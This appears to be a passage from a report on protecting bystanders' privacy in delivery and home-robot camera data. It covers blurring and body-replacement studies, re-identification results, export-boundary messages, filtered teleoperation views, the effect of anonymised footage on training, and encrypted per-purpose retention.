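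For a robot that steers by the original frames, this loss matters only in recordings. An operator that studies pedestrian behaviour could save the keypoints before blurring, though gait software might then use them to identify people. The loss may also matter less for teaching robots skills. In *HABIT* (2026), policies trained on face-blurred video performed within one trial in 20 of those trained on the originals on each task.

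### Clothes, gait, surroundings and voices

Face blurring leaves everything below the chin visible. In *Generative Video Anonymization*, Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026) measured how much this reveals about who a person is. They altered 50 video clips of people in several ways. They then gave recognition software pictures of a person from the first part of an original clip and used it to search for that person in the last part of the altered clips. Guessing would succeed about 2% of the time.

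| What the software changed | Found by body and clothes | Found by face | Found by gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.0% | 98.4% | 83.0% |
| Replaced the face | 97.5% | 22.4% | 76.6% |
| Blurred the whole person | 78.7% | 68.2% | 61.7% |
| Replaced the whole person (MOSAIC) | 24.5% | 4.9% | 42.6% |
| Filled the person with grey | 6.1% | 4.1% | 21.3% |

Replacing the face did nothing against software that looks at bodies and clothes. The blur did poorly even against face recognition, probably because the researchers used the same strength for every clip, which was too weak for large faces. MOSAIC, the group's own system, replaces the person with a different one doing the same thing. It reduced every kind of recognition but kept the original person's movements, and therefore much of their gait. *StablePrivacy* (Bharadwaj, Danier and colleagues, 2026) reports the same limit for another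 system that replaces whole people, which only halved gait recognition. That system also deliberately keeps some of the original clothing's type and colour so that the pictures remain useful for training.

Recognition is easier in these clips than it would be in a robot's footage, because each clip shows a person in the same clothes and the same scene throughout. On video that Chen and colleagues recorded with camera glasses in a Vienna museum, the software found people by body and clothes only 29.4% of the time, even when the video was unaltered. As before, replacing the face made no difference. For the example robot, the results apply most directly to recordings from a single day. The software could use a woman's coat to link footage of her outside her house to footage of her near a clinic an hour later, even with her face blurred in both. Linking her across several weeks would depend more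 on gait and build.

Grey fill protects best and is the simplest to run. It destroys gestures and posture, and the gait program could still get some information from the moving outline. Filling a plain rectangle instead would hide the outline too. A grey rectangle where a person stood is often enough for engineers who use the log to find out why a robot stopped.

Even when software covers a person completely, the surroundings can still identify them, for example if a grey rectangle comes out of the same front door every morning. Buettner and colleagues point out that company names and phone numbers on vans can also identify people. Their software can search for text, but only if an operator chooses to. Blurring house numbers doesn't help much if the log contains the coordinates.

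Sound needs separate treatment. The patent application suggests distorting voices, deleting the stretches that contain speech, or recording only certain frequencies, so that the robot can still detect an ambulance. Distortion may hide who is speaking but leave the words clear, and conversations often include names. Deleting speech works only if the software detects it, so missed detections are a problem here too. Hughes and colleagues avoided this problem by recording no sound.

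## What can a robot send out in place of raw video?

A robot can send only the facts that a recipient needs instead of a redacted picture, which still shows every face the software missed. For instance, the example robot can report to its route-planning service that a parked van has left a gap 80 centimetres wide. The service has no use for a picture of the sidewalk, even a blurred one.

Engineers can build this into the robot as a checkpoint. On the inside, the robot's own software uses sharp images, depth and whatever else the sensors record. Only messages in a fixed format pass to the outside, with a separate format for each recipient. Xu and Ayday (2026), in *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, call this checkpoint an export boundary. For the example robot, the messages might look like this:

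| Recipient | What the robot could send | What it could still give away |
|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Which stretch of sidewalk is blocked, and how much room is left | Very little about any one person |
| Customer's app | Position, arrival time, "lid opened" | When the customer is at home |
| Engineers studying a sudden stop | Unlabelled boxes around obstacles, with their speeds | That an adult and a child walked past, and when |
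| Engineers studying how pedestrians move | Positions of people's joints | Gait |
| Remote operator at a kerb | A depth image, with people drawn as plain boxes | Roughly how many people are there, and how tall they are |

When detection software misses someone, a fixed format such as a list of obstacles reveals less than redacted video does. If the software overlooks a woman, the video shows her face unblurred, while the list only lacks an entry for her. The list can't include her face unless an engineer later adds a field for images.

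Sending only selected fields requires the operator to know beforehand what each recipient will need. Avride's AI model searches snapshots for trouble on the street, and no short list of fields covers every kind of trouble. Engineers debugging a robot also don't know in advance which detail will explain a fault. Boston Dynamics' *Stretch Privacy Notice*, which covers a warehouse robot, describes service logs that customers send to the company for technical analysis. These logs contain raw sensor data and may include camera images.

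### Giving programs results, not images

In 2013 Jana, Narayanan and Shmatikov published Darkly, a system that keeps raw camera images from third-party vision programs running on a device. Such a program normally asks a software library for a camera frame and receives the whole picture. Under Darkly it receives only a reference, which it can pass to the library's functions but can't open. The functions return results such as an object's position, or a rough sketch if the program needs some idea of shape. Twenty existing programs ran on Darkly with few or no changes, and most worked as well as before.

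Robot researchers have since applied the same idea to individual tasks. Xu and Ayday mention one system in which the robot itself labels a map of the home and then discards the images. In another, a cloud service detects objects from data that a neural network has processed to suppress sensitive details.

Messages without pictures can still reveal a lot. An export boundary would have kept Azdoufal out of the live feeds from DJI's vacuums, but the packets that listed rooms and obstacles would probably have passed through it as ordinary status reports.

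### Three tasks in 120 simulated rooms

Xu and Ayday used AI2-THOR, a simulator with 120 household scenes of four types, such as kitchens and bedrooms, to measure how much such messages reveal. They trained attack software on 80 scenes, chose the best version with another 20 and tested it on the last 20. The attacker received the complete message and knew its format, but got nothing else from inside the robot. Xu and Ayday assumed the robot's own sensing software could be trusted, so their results don't cover a hacked robot or a company that secretly keeps the video.

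For navigation, a planning service needs a map of where the floor is free. Researchers have compared three kinds. A metric map gives the free floor in real measurements. A normalised map keeps the floor's shape but drops its scale and position. A topological map lists only which spots connect to which, like a subway map. The robot can store the true location of each spot without sending it, and still follow the route that the service returns.

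The robot completed all 1,000 test trips with each map, on routes of the same average quality, but the attacks gave very different results. In one attack, the software received a copy of a map with 30% of its entries dropped and noise added to the numbers, and had to pick the matching scene from the 20. The researchers call success at this *linkability*. In the other attacks, the software guessed the type of room and whether it contained a privacy-sensitive object. These guesses were scored from 0 to 1, based on how often they were right and how many of the true cases the software found, averaged over the categories.

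| Map sent | Linked to its scene | Linked to its scene, second set of homes | Room type | Sensitive object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | 97.0% | 100% | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Normalised | 53.2% | 57.3% | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Topological | 78.2% | 49.7% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| No information | 5% | 5% | 0.10 | 0.44 |

The second set consists of 120 computer-generated houses from ProcTHOR, which runs on the same simulator. In both sets, the metric map was the easiest to link and didn't improve the trips, so an operator can drop it with no measurable loss. The choice between the other two is less clear. The topological map contains less information than the normalised map, but it was easier to link in the first set and harder in the second, so removing more detail doesn't reliably protect people more. The researchers are cautious about these rankings because 20 test scenes leave wide margins of error.

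The 97% comes from test maps that were damaged copies of stored ones. On a second visit, the robot would find chairs moved and doors shut, so the result doesn't establish that an attacker could recognise a home from a map made a week later.

The most worrying result for operators is how much the strength of the attack mattered. The software scored 0.41 on sensitive objects when it used only a summary of the metric map, no better than with no information, and 0.93 when it used the full layout and the accompanying counts. In 26 of the 33 pairs of message and attack that Xu and Ayday checked, the attack had at first used only part of the message. A company that tests its exports with a simple attack could easily conclude that they are safe.

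For collision checking, the message listed each obstacle as an unlabelled box with a position and a size. The attack software still identified the kind of object with a score of 0.70 across about 90 kinds, compared with 0.002 for always guessing the most common kind. Rounding every number to the nearest 10 centimetres lowered the attack's score to 0.56, but it also lowered the accuracy of the collision checks from 1.00 to 0.95, probably because rounding can move the centre of a box by five centimetres and each edge by another 2.5, which is more than the five-centimetre safety margin. Rounding the edges outward would avoid missed collisions but close off some narrow gaps. It also wouldn't hide the type of room, which the software identified perfectly from both the exact and the rounded boxes.

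The clearest gain came from hiding what the robot was looking for. If a woman asks her home robot to fetch her pills, sending the label "pills" to a planning service reveals something about her health. The robot can instead find the pills itself and send only the region where they are. In the experiment, sending a region instead of a label cut the attacker's score for naming the target from 1.000 to 0.077, and the robot reached its target 99.5% of the time with both methods.

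The attacker scored 1.000 just by reading the label. The service still received the layout of the floor, so the scores for room type (0.64) and sensitive objects (0.91) were the same with the region as with the label. The robot only had to reach the target, and picking something up may require more detail.

### What carries over to people

AI2-THOR's scenes contain no people, so these percentages don't apply to bystanders. But removing the label from a shape doesn't hide what it is, and that holds for people too. A box 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide that moves at 1.4 metres a second is obviously a person.

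In the example robot's log of sudden stops, the woman and her son at 8:40 would appear as two boxes, perhaps 1.7 and 1.2 metres tall. Height rounded to 10 centimetres identifies hardly anyone by itself, because about half of all women fall within the 10-centimetre band around the average. But a neighbour could still recognise the pair from the time and address in the log. Xu and Ayday didn't test what an attacker learns from many messages over time, which is the usual situation with a sidewalk robot. To find out why the robot braked, an engineer needs the distance to each box but not the street or the date, and leaving out the street and date makes it much harder to link one day's log to the next.

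More detailed shapes can identify people directly. For *LidarGait* (2023), Shen, Fan and colleagues recorded 1,050 people walking past a dense lidar of the kind used on self-driving cars. Given a new recording, their software picked the right person more than 80% of the time. A delivery robot with a cheaper lidar would get fewer points on each person, although it passes much closer. People who meet the same fleet every day are the most exposed.

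Skeletons, the positions of a person's joints in each frame, leave out the face and clothes but preserve stride length, rhythm and limb proportions, which can help identify someone. Programs that recognise people by gait from skeletons alone tend to do well on laboratory recordings and much worse on people walking about freely, so the risk is real but hard to quantify. Chen and colleagues found that even an outline filled in grey can be enough to identify a person. A robot can avoid most of the problem by interpreting the movement itself and sending a conclusion, such as "about to cross from the left", instead of the joints.

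Disguising a three-dimensional map may not work either. Robots and phones can find their position by matching camera images to a stored cloud of 3D points, and software can reconstruct a recognisable image of a room from such a cloud. In 2019 Speciale and colleagues proposed replacing each point with a line through it in a random direction. A server can still calculate the camera's position from the lines, but not where each point was on its line.

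Two years later, Chelani, Kahl and Sattler showed how to recover the points approximately. The lines through neighbouring points on a wall or a table tend to pass closest to each other near the original points, so software can estimate where a point was by comparing its line with many neighbouring lines and finding where the closest approaches cluster. Mapping software usually discards things that move, so a passer-by seldom ends up in such a map, but someone asleep on a sofa might.

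### What does a remote operator need to see?

Messages can't easily replace a remote operator's view, because companies call in an operator when the software can't make sense of the scene. The same limitation weakens redaction, which relies on similar software to recognise what to hide. Butler, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots*, therefore looked for filters that obscure the whole picture without having to recognise anything in it.

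In an initial survey, 50 people answered questions about a home robot that a remote worker steers. When asked what would concern them, before any mention of privacy, 22 named privacy and 18 named harm to people or property. These concerns conflict because an operator who sees less may cause more accidents.

In a second survey, 47 people saw pictures of nine household objects, including a credit card and a pregnancy test, through four filters. One filter blurred the picture, one reduced it to outlines, one merged neighbouring pixels of similar colour into flat patches, and one did the same and then shifted the colours. Participants were most comfortable with the two patch filters, especially the one with shifted colours. Most (59%) would let an operator see clearer images under some conditions, for example if certain objects or rooms stayed hidden, while 19% agreed without conditions and 16%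 refused.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 18 participants and a PR2, a research robot with two arms. Each participant had four minutes to pick up three objects from a table and put them in a box, using only what appeared on a screen. The robot stood behind a barrier in the same room. Every participant worked with three views:

- The clean view showed the camera picture and a 3D view of the scene, both unfiltered.
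- The obscured view showed the picture in flat patches of shifted colour, and the 3D view contained only the objects on the table, without colour.
- The box view showed nothing but a plain box around each object.

After each attempt, participants took a quiz on what the robot had been looking at, such as medication or political literature. Then they steered the robot again, this time trying only to learn as much as possible for the quiz.

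Participants placed about as many objects in the box with the obscured view as with the clean one. They rated the obscured view 0.67 points lower for ease of use but 2.06 points better for privacy. When they tried to spy, they pushed objects around to read labels and held things up to the camera. This doubled their quiz scores with the clean view but did not raise them significantly with the obscured or box view. The box view was hard to use at first, but participants improved a great deal with practice, so a filter that seems too strict to new users may work well once they are used to it.

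This is encouraging, but a study of 18 people moving at most three objects each could easily miss a moderate difference in performance. Butler and colleagues tested a single task and didn't measure how often operators knocked things over. They also point out that they didn't study bystanders. The obscured 3D view would have left out anyone standing near the table, because it kept only the objects on the table. A robot that drives among people can't simply leave them out of the operator's view.

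In *Privacy, Utility, and Cognitive Load in Remote Presence Systems* (2019), Klow, Proby and colleagues compared unfiltered video with a depth image and two filters that show only edges, in a navigation task. They also examined whether drivers take in less private information when they are busy steering. Their experiment extends the work of Butler and colleagues but doesn't replicate it, because the task and filters are different.

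For the example robot, stuck at a kerb, a similar view could combine a depth image of the ground with a plain box for each person. A person half a metre wide and three metres away would be 100 pixels wide in a 640-pixel-wide picture, which is plenty for steering around them. The operator would not see gestures, though, and might need to know whether someone is waving the robot on. A button could show a clear picture for a few seconds and record who pressed it and why. Filters don't stop every kind of spying, because an operator who sees only boxes can still make the robot follow someone.

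### What 1X and Tau Robotics offer

Two companies now sell home robots that remote operators steer, and they have made nearly opposite choices about what those operators see. 1X's humanoid, Neo, costs $20,000 or $499 a month, and the company planned to start deliveries in 2026. According to 1X's product page, *NEO*, the robot works by itself by default, and owners can schedule a company "Expert" for chores it doesn't know. Operators may do much more than that at first. Merritt reports that Neo did none of its tasks autonomously in a test with a Wall Street Journal reporter.

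Tau Robotics sends humanoid robots to clean homes in San Francisco for $30 an hour. A person steers each robot throughout the visit. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) describes a pilot programme open to 1,000 households. By September, the robots had cleaned more than 50 homes, according to *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (Min, 2026). The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) covers the company's terms in detail.

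| | Neo, as announced | Tau, according to its terms |
|---|---|---|
| When an operator watches | In scheduled sessions, with the owner's approval | Throughout every visit |
| People in view | The company can blur them | Not blurred |
| Rooms | The owner sets no-go zones | No bedrooms or bathrooms unless the customer opts in; the customer can exclude other areas |
| Sound | Four microphones | Microphones off |
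| People nearby | Rings on the robot's ears change colour when an operator is active | An adult must be home, and anyone present can stop the visit |

Neo's controls are promises, and sources differ on the details. *NEO Home Robot*, the launch announcement by Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), mentions the scheduled experts but not blurring, no-go zones or owner approval, which come from press coverage. The Robot Report describes blurring of faces, whereas The Jerusalem Post reports that the company can blur whole figures. If the software hid only the face, an operator could still recognise a regular visitor.

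1X's announcement gives no figures for how often the blurring detects people or how well operators work with it on. The experiment by Butler and colleagues can't supply these figures, since its participants handled objects on a table with nobody in view, an easier job than steering a 30-kilogram robot around a blurred toddler.

No-go zones restrict only where the robot walks, so a robot in the hallway can still look through an open bedroom door. Neo has two wide-angle cameras of 8.85 megapixels, each with about 29 times as many pixels as the example robot's 640 by 480. To keep a room private, the software would have to black out every part of the picture that lies inside the zone. A robot that measures depth and knows its position on a map could do this at the export boundary, but the coverage of Neo describes limits only on its movement.

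The owner's approval doesn't help a guest, who may not know that anyone has asked for it. The ear rings are more useful. *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (Unpublished, 2025) reports that they change colour while an operator is active. But according to 1X's product page, they also indicate things like battery level and attention, so a visiting plumber would have to know which colour means somebody is watching.

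1X has a commercial reason to keep these controls optional. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better." Owners can opt out of helping to improve the robot, according to a company FAQ quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), but guests have no such setting.

Tau limits who receives its robots' video but does almost nothing to limit what the video shows. Cameras on the robot's head and wrists record the whole visit, and Tau trains its AI on the unblurred recordings. The live feed goes only to operator stations inside Tau's facility, and PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that the operators are employees who have passed background checks. A labelling contractor can view recordings but not download them. This is stricter than the arrangement that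 led to the Roomba leak, though a contractor can still photograph a screen. Tau's terms also allow remote access to saved video from outside the facility.

Tau lets anyone present stop the visit, a power bystanders don't have on a sidewalk. A flatmate who comes home halfway through can end the recording if someone tells her she can. But the customer then loses the $30 unless Tau decides to refund it, so the flatmate may feel awkward about asking. Stopping the visit also doesn't erase what the cameras have already recorded of her.

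Tau's first 50 homes show that operators can clean with unfiltered video, but not that they need it. The company could test whether they do by hiding people in the live view on half of its visits and comparing the time taken and the number of things broken.

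## Do robots learn worse from recordings with people hidden?

Tau trains its AI on unblurred video of its customers' homes, and 1X's chief executive says the company can't improve its Neo robot without data from the robot's owners. Both companies need recordings because their robots learn from examples. To test whether the examples have to show recognisable people, researchers have trained the same software on original pictures and on pictures with the people hidden. Blurring faces usually makes little difference, but hiding whole bodies can leave the software almost unable to recognise a real person, which would be dangerous in a robot that uses sidewalks.

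### What the footage teaches

Companies use the footage to train perception models, which find and label things such as kerbs and pedestrians, and robot policies, which turn camera images and instructions into movements.

A policy needs training examples with people in them if the robot will work near people. The *HABIT* dataset contains 164 hours of recordings in which a person shares a workspace with a two-armed robot that someone else controls. In early recordings of one task, the operators stopped the arms whenever the person reached in, and the policy trained on those recordings often hit the person. Once the operators began pulling the arms back instead, the policy learned to get out of the way, which it couldn't have learned from recordings of a robot working alone.

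Blurring a face removes gaze and expression. A delivery robot could use gaze to guess whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb, and a care robot might need expression to recognise that someone is in pain. Hiding the whole body also removes the hands, which a robot has to see to take a cup from someone or follow a pointing finger.

A company can keep some of these cues without keeping the face. Buettner and colleagues point out that labellers need to know which way a head is turned, and blurring also makes body keypoints harder to detect. But their software already estimates each head's angle to decide whether to blur it, so a company could save that angle with the blurred picture.

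### Six tasks with blurred faces

HABIT tested face blurring by training two versions of π0.5, a policy model from the company Physical Intelligence. One version trained on about 200 recordings per task, and the other on the same recordings with the faces blurred. Each version attempted each task 20 times with a person present. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot completed every step correctly and in the agreed order, without touching the person or anything they were holding.

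| Task | What the person does | Success, original faces | Success, blurred faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table serving | Lays a napkin while the robot holds up the dishes | 95% | 95% |
| Shelf cleaning | Lifts objects so the robot can dust under them | 45% | 50% |
| Waste sorting | Sorts bottles while the robot sorts cans | 65% | 70% |
| Box packaging | Packs one box while the robot packs another | 85% | 90% |
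| Donut serving | Points to a donut | 95% | 95% |
| Food storage | Points to a container | 70% | 75% |

The two versions never differed by more than one attempt in 20, and the version trained on blurred faces was never worse. The researchers conclude that the policy relies on posture, arm movements and the workspace, which remain visible when only the face is blurred.

However, 20 attempts can't rule out a large difference. If both versions really succeed 70% of the time, the gap between their measured scores will vary by chance, with a 95% margin of about

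1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20) = 0.28

or 28 percentage points either way. Narrowing the margin to ten points would take about 160 attempts per version for each task. Adding the six tasks together helps. The original version succeeded in 91 of 120 attempts and the blurred one in 95, a difference of three points with a margin of about 11. Blurring could therefore have cost up to about seven points on average, but a much larger loss is unlikely.

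None of the six tasks depends on gaze or expression. The person points with a hand, and the written instruction also says which donut or container to use. The model was pretrained on other data, so the blurring affected only the last stage of its training. The researchers don't report blurring the robot's live camera during the tests. If they left it sharp, the result is more useful, because a policy can then learn from blurred faces and work among unblurred ones.

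Face blurring still leaves the body recognisable. In *ReGenHuman*, Sun, Barkataki and colleagues (2026) found that software correctly matched people with blurred faces 86.6% of the time even after they had changed clothes, compared with 17.4% when their whole bodies were blacked out.

HABIT did not train any policy on recordings with people's whole bodies hidden, but another of its tests suggests that bodies matter more than faces. When the person wore colours that were missing from the training data, average success fell from 75.8% to 65.0%. With people of unfamiliar build, it fell to 64.2%. These drops are about as large as chance could produce in 120 attempts, but success fell in both tests. In the pointing tasks, the robot also followed gestures less reliably when the person's build was unfamiliar.

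### Do detectors trained on hidden people recognise real ones?

Researchers have studied perception models for longer. They usually train a detector on pictures with people hidden and test it on unaltered ones, because a working robot sees people who aren't hidden. The score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds more people, locates them more accurately and raises fewer false alarms.

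Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, compared several ways of hiding people in two sets of driving pictures, Cityscapes and BDD100K. Mirlach, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *R-LiViT*, blurred 5,122 faces, number plates and other identifying details in pictures of German road junctions. In November 2026, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested their system for replacing whole people on online videos. The table gives the scores for detecting people, which aren't comparable between rows because the pictures differ.

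| Training pictures | Unaltered | Faces blurred | Bodies blurred | Bodies filled with grey | Bodies replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (Hukkelås and Lindseth) | 35.0 | 34.9 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 20.3 |
| BDD100K (Hukkelås and Lindseth) | 32.0 | 31.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 12.8 |
| Road junctions (Mirlach and colleagues) | 37.7 | 37.6 | – | – | – |
| Online videos (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | 44.2 | – | – | – | 34.8 |

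Face blurring made almost no difference in any of the three sets of street pictures. Mirlach and colleagues also trained two other detectors, and the largest change was 0.6 points, less than the variation between repeated runs of the same detector.

Their camera was 4.5 metres above the street, though, and most of the people were far away. Hukkelås and Lindseth found a clear drop in accuracy with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people are often close to the camera. Face-detection software found a face on 64% of the people in COCO, compared with 25% in Cityscapes and 7% in BDD100K. Blurring the faces lowered the score for locating people in COCO from 55.7 to 50.3, while replacing them with synthetic faces lowered it only to 54.3. A home robot, or a delivery robot one metre from a pedestrian, records pictures more like those in COCO, so synthetic faces may be worth the extra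 computing for these robots.

Hiding whole bodies did far more damage. A detector learns what a person looks like from the areas labelled "person". If those areas are all grey cut-outs, it learns to detect grey cut-outs and misses real people. Grey fill is therefore close to useless for training a person detector, although it best prevented re-identification in the tests by Chen, Thaqi and colleagues.

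The effect of blurring bodies is more disputed. In *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Zwick, Klemp and colleagues (2024) trained a different program on Cityscapes and scored it by overlap, from 0 to 1. Blurring bodies raised its score for pedestrians from 0.84 to 0.90, while solid fill cut it to 0.006. They don't explain why worse pictures should produce a better model, and I would not plan a robot's training around that result.

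Replacing people with synthetic ones preserves more, but the loss is still large. Bharadwaj and colleagues' system scored 34.8, against 34.4 for DeepPrivacy2, the older generator that Hukkelås and Lindseth had used. The loss was smaller for recognising what people are doing, partly because the background often reveals the action, as a golf course does. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 77.5%, and from 64.1% to 58.0% with the backgrounds blacked out. More realistic images don't necessarily train better models. On a small set of videos, a newer generator made sharper people than Bharadwaj and colleagues' system, but the model trained on them was less accurate (32.4% against 35.5%).

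If the example robot's detector misses a person, the robot won't necessarily hit them, because a distance sensor can stop it for any obstacle. But the robot has to recognize a person to expect them to move. A company that trains on footage with hidden bodies should test the detector on real, unaltered people before using it on the street.

### Effects on other objects

Hiding people can also make nearby objects harder to recognise. Chen, Eberhardinger and Maucher (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval*, review a 2024 study in which detectors trained on pictures with hidden people got worse at recognising objects that often appear beside people. *Evaluation of Human Visual Privacy Protection* (2025) reports that when software looked for objects in pictures with people already hidden, most were still easy to find, but bicycles and motorcycles were harder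 because the hidden riders overlapped them. Wheelchairs, prams and white canes are nearly always next to a person too, so a sidewalk robot's training set would need special care with them.

The choice of detector may also matter. Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues (2025), in *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models*, trained several detectors to find vehicles in 26,646 traffic-camera pictures from Bengaluru, with and without blurred faces and plates. With blurring, two versions of a detector called RT-DETR lost less than one point out of 100, while two versions of YOLO11 lost four to five. The larger YOLO11 model lost most on vans, from 43 to 28, but blurring covers very little of a van, so it probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The researchers report no repeated runs, so some of the difference may be chance.

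Their project also shows that training on blurred data doesn't prevent people from seeing the original pictures. More than 560 students labelled the pictures before the researchers blurred them, so the labellers saw everyone, as in the Roomba case. The results for distant faces suggest that blurring first would have reduced accuracy only slightly.

These findings also weaken the European legal case for training on recognisable faces. An operator would struggle to explain why blurred faces aren't enough for detecting pedestrians at a distance. It would have a better case for tasks that need gaze or expression, but it could collect that data from people who have agreed to be recorded.

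### Recording people who have agreed

HABIT was recorded with consent. The people in it were employees who signed a form describing the cameras and the public release of the data. The company promised that refusing wouldn't affect their job evaluations, and an ethics reviewer from outside the recording team was available for complaints. The company also blurred their faces, although the form allowed it to publish them. Employees may still find it hard to refuse an employer, and anyone who withdraws after publication can't get back copies others have downloaded.

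Staged datasets are small, but they can reduce the number of recordings needed to learn a new task. All of HABIT is about as much as the example robot would record in 12 days, working 14 hours a day. The researchers first trained π0.5 on recordings of 41 other tasks with people present, then on a waste-sorting task. It succeeded as often with 50 waste-sorting recordings as it did with 200 without the earlier training. On both tasks where they tried it, combining recordings of the robot working alone with recordings that included a person also worked better than using either set by itself, whether or not a person was present during the test.

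A delivery company could similarly train its software to recognise kerbs, doors and road surfaces using street footage without people, and pedestrians using footage of paid volunteers. If nine in ten of the example robot's 50,000 daily pictures contained someone, about 5,000 pictures without people would remain. Those would come mostly from quiet streets, so the company would also need some crowded scenes. It could cover the people in those scenes with grey and set the training software to ignore the covered areas, so that the detector doesn't learn to recognise people as grey shapes.

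The main weakness of staged footage is its lack of variety. HABIT used ten people in one room, and the policy did worse with unfamiliar clothes and builds. Volunteers for a sidewalk robot should include children with their parents, wheelchair users and people in winter coats, even though they are harder to recruit than office staff.

### Simulation and training on the robot

Simulated pedestrians have no privacy to protect, and nobody has to label them because the simulator records exactly where each one is. Engineers can also simulate a child running in front of the robot as often as they like. However, detectors trained on real pictures in which people's bodies had been replaced with artificial ones were much worse at finding real people. Simulating a whole street is different from pasting artificial people into real pictures, but these results are a good reason to finish training with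 real footage of people who consented to be recorded.

Another option is to train the software on the robot and delete the footage afterwards. This could work well for predicting where pedestrians will go, because the robot can predict where a woman will be in one second, wait, and compare the prediction with her actual position. It can do this with boxes and positions alone. Large policies would be much harder to train on a small robot. HABIT used eight H100 data-centre processors for each training run, and one of those can draw 700 watts, far more than a small robot can spare.

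In federated learning, many robots each train a copy of a model and send the company only their changes to it. *FedVLA* applies this method to robot manipulation policies. The recordings stay on the robot, but researchers have reconstructed training pictures from such changes. Sun and colleagues warn that attackers can also recover identifying frames from a trained model's weights.

*Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy* (Christie, Parekh and Losey, 2025) describes how a personalised policy's behaviour can also reveal its owner's habits, such as which foods they like, to anyone who runs it. The paper's method gives each user a secret key that changes the network's weights. With the right key the robot follows that user's preferences, and with a wrong one it returns to its standard behaviour. This protects owners from other people who use the robot. But a visitor whose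 habits ended up in the training data has no key, so the robot has to leave visitors out of its training.

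## How long is footage kept, and for which purposes?

If a robot trained on its own footage, it could delete the footage the same night, but companies that upload recordings have to decide how long to keep them. An engineer may need a clip for a week to find a fault, a lawyer may want it for years in case someone sues, and the training team would rather keep it indefinitely. Well-established techniques let a company set a separate deletion deadline for each purpose. Some operators publish such deadlines, but Serve Robotics and Coco publish none for their robots' video.

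### Making footage expire

The simplest way to delete footage is to record over it, as the Stockholm ticket inspectors' cameras did. The example robot could use a ring buffer, which would keep only its latest 60 seconds of video this way. Deletion is then automatic, and a thief who takes the robot gets only one minute of video.

An event such as a bump, a hard stop or someone forcing the lid triggers the robot to save the contents of its buffer as an *event record*. The robot labels the record with a purpose, such as "collision", and an expiry date. The storage software opens the record only for programs that serve that purpose, and deletes it on the expiry date.

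Coco already does something similar with its sidewalk map. *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes* (Gioino, 2026) describes how the company's software sorts obstacles into categories that determine how long they stay on the map, such as six hours for a toppled e-scooter or a week for construction work. The software can extend the period if the next robot finds the obstacle still there. Structural faults stay on the map until the city repairs them.

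A label protects footage only if every program follows it, so a careful operator also uses encryption. The robot encrypts each clip with its own random key, then encrypts that key with a second key reserved for one purpose. Staff who investigate collisions hold the collision key and can't open clips saved only for mapping. If a clip serves two purposes, the robot encrypts a copy of the clip's key for each.

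The company deletes the clip by destroying its encryption keys. The encrypted file may survive on a disk, but nobody can read it. This is more reliable than overwriting the file on the robot, because flash storage spreads writes across the chip and can leave old data in places that ordinary software doesn't reach.

The purpose keys have to change often. If one key covered every collision record, the company couldn't destroy January's records without losing February's. If the example robot uses a new key each day for each of three purposes, and the retention period is 30 days, it needs only 90 purpose keys at a time. At 32 bytes each, they take up less than three kilobytes.

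### How much does a trigger save?

The example robot operates for 14 hours, or 50,400 seconds, a day. If ten triggers a day each save 60 seconds of video, the robot keeps 600 seconds, or about 1.2% of what its camera captures. Over 30 days that comes to five hours of video, compared with 420 hours if it saved everything.

The result depends almost entirely on how often the trigger fires. Suppose the engineers, worried about missing a near miss, set it to fire whenever a person comes within two metres, and the robot passes 1,000 people a day. Many of the one-minute clips will overlap. If the encounters come at random times, the share of the day that the robot saves is roughly

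1 − e^(−60 × 1,000 ÷ 50,400) = 0.70

A hundred triggers a day would save 11% of the day's footage. A trigger that fires for each passer-by would save 70% of the footage, including clips of all 1,000 passers-by, so the share of time saved understates the effect on bystanders. Ten hard stops a day would save clips of about 12 people, or somewhat more if the stops happen mostly on crowded sidewalks.

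Under Knightscope's *Privacy Policy*, its security robots overwrite raw video within 30 days, but the company keeps clips linked to detection alerts for the life of the customer's contract, which could be years. These alerts are often about people, so the footage most likely to show someone may also be kept longest. An operator that advertises quick deletion of raw video should therefore also publish how often its robots generate alerts.

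### What survives the deadline

Companies back up their storage in case a disk fails, and deleting the main copy of the footage doesn't delete the backups. Knightscope mentions backups and replication between data centres in its policy but gives no separate retention period for them. If the footage is encrypted, destroying the encryption key makes every copy unreadable at once, unless a backup also contains the key.

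Copies made for labelling are harder to control. Someone has to decrypt a picture before a labeller can outline a pedestrian in it, and the training team may then convert it to another format and lose the expiry date. That copy stays readable even after the original key is destroyed. Operators can hide people before making the copy, or let labellers work only through the company's own software, as Tau does.

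Deleting a clip also doesn't undo training that has already used it, and a company is unlikely to train a new model every time a clip expires. The company therefore has to protect the woman and her son before training starts.

Lawsuits can stop deletion. In the United States, a company that expects to be sued generally has to preserve relevant evidence (a legal hold). The Chicago suits, which accuse Coco and Serve of collecting too much, may therefore require both companies to keep recordings they would otherwise have deleted. If each clip has its own encryption key, a company can encrypt the disputed clip's key with a new key reserved for the legal case, then destroy the day's other keys on schedule. An operator with a single key for all its footage would have to preserve all of it, including the people not involved in the dispute.

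### What operators publish

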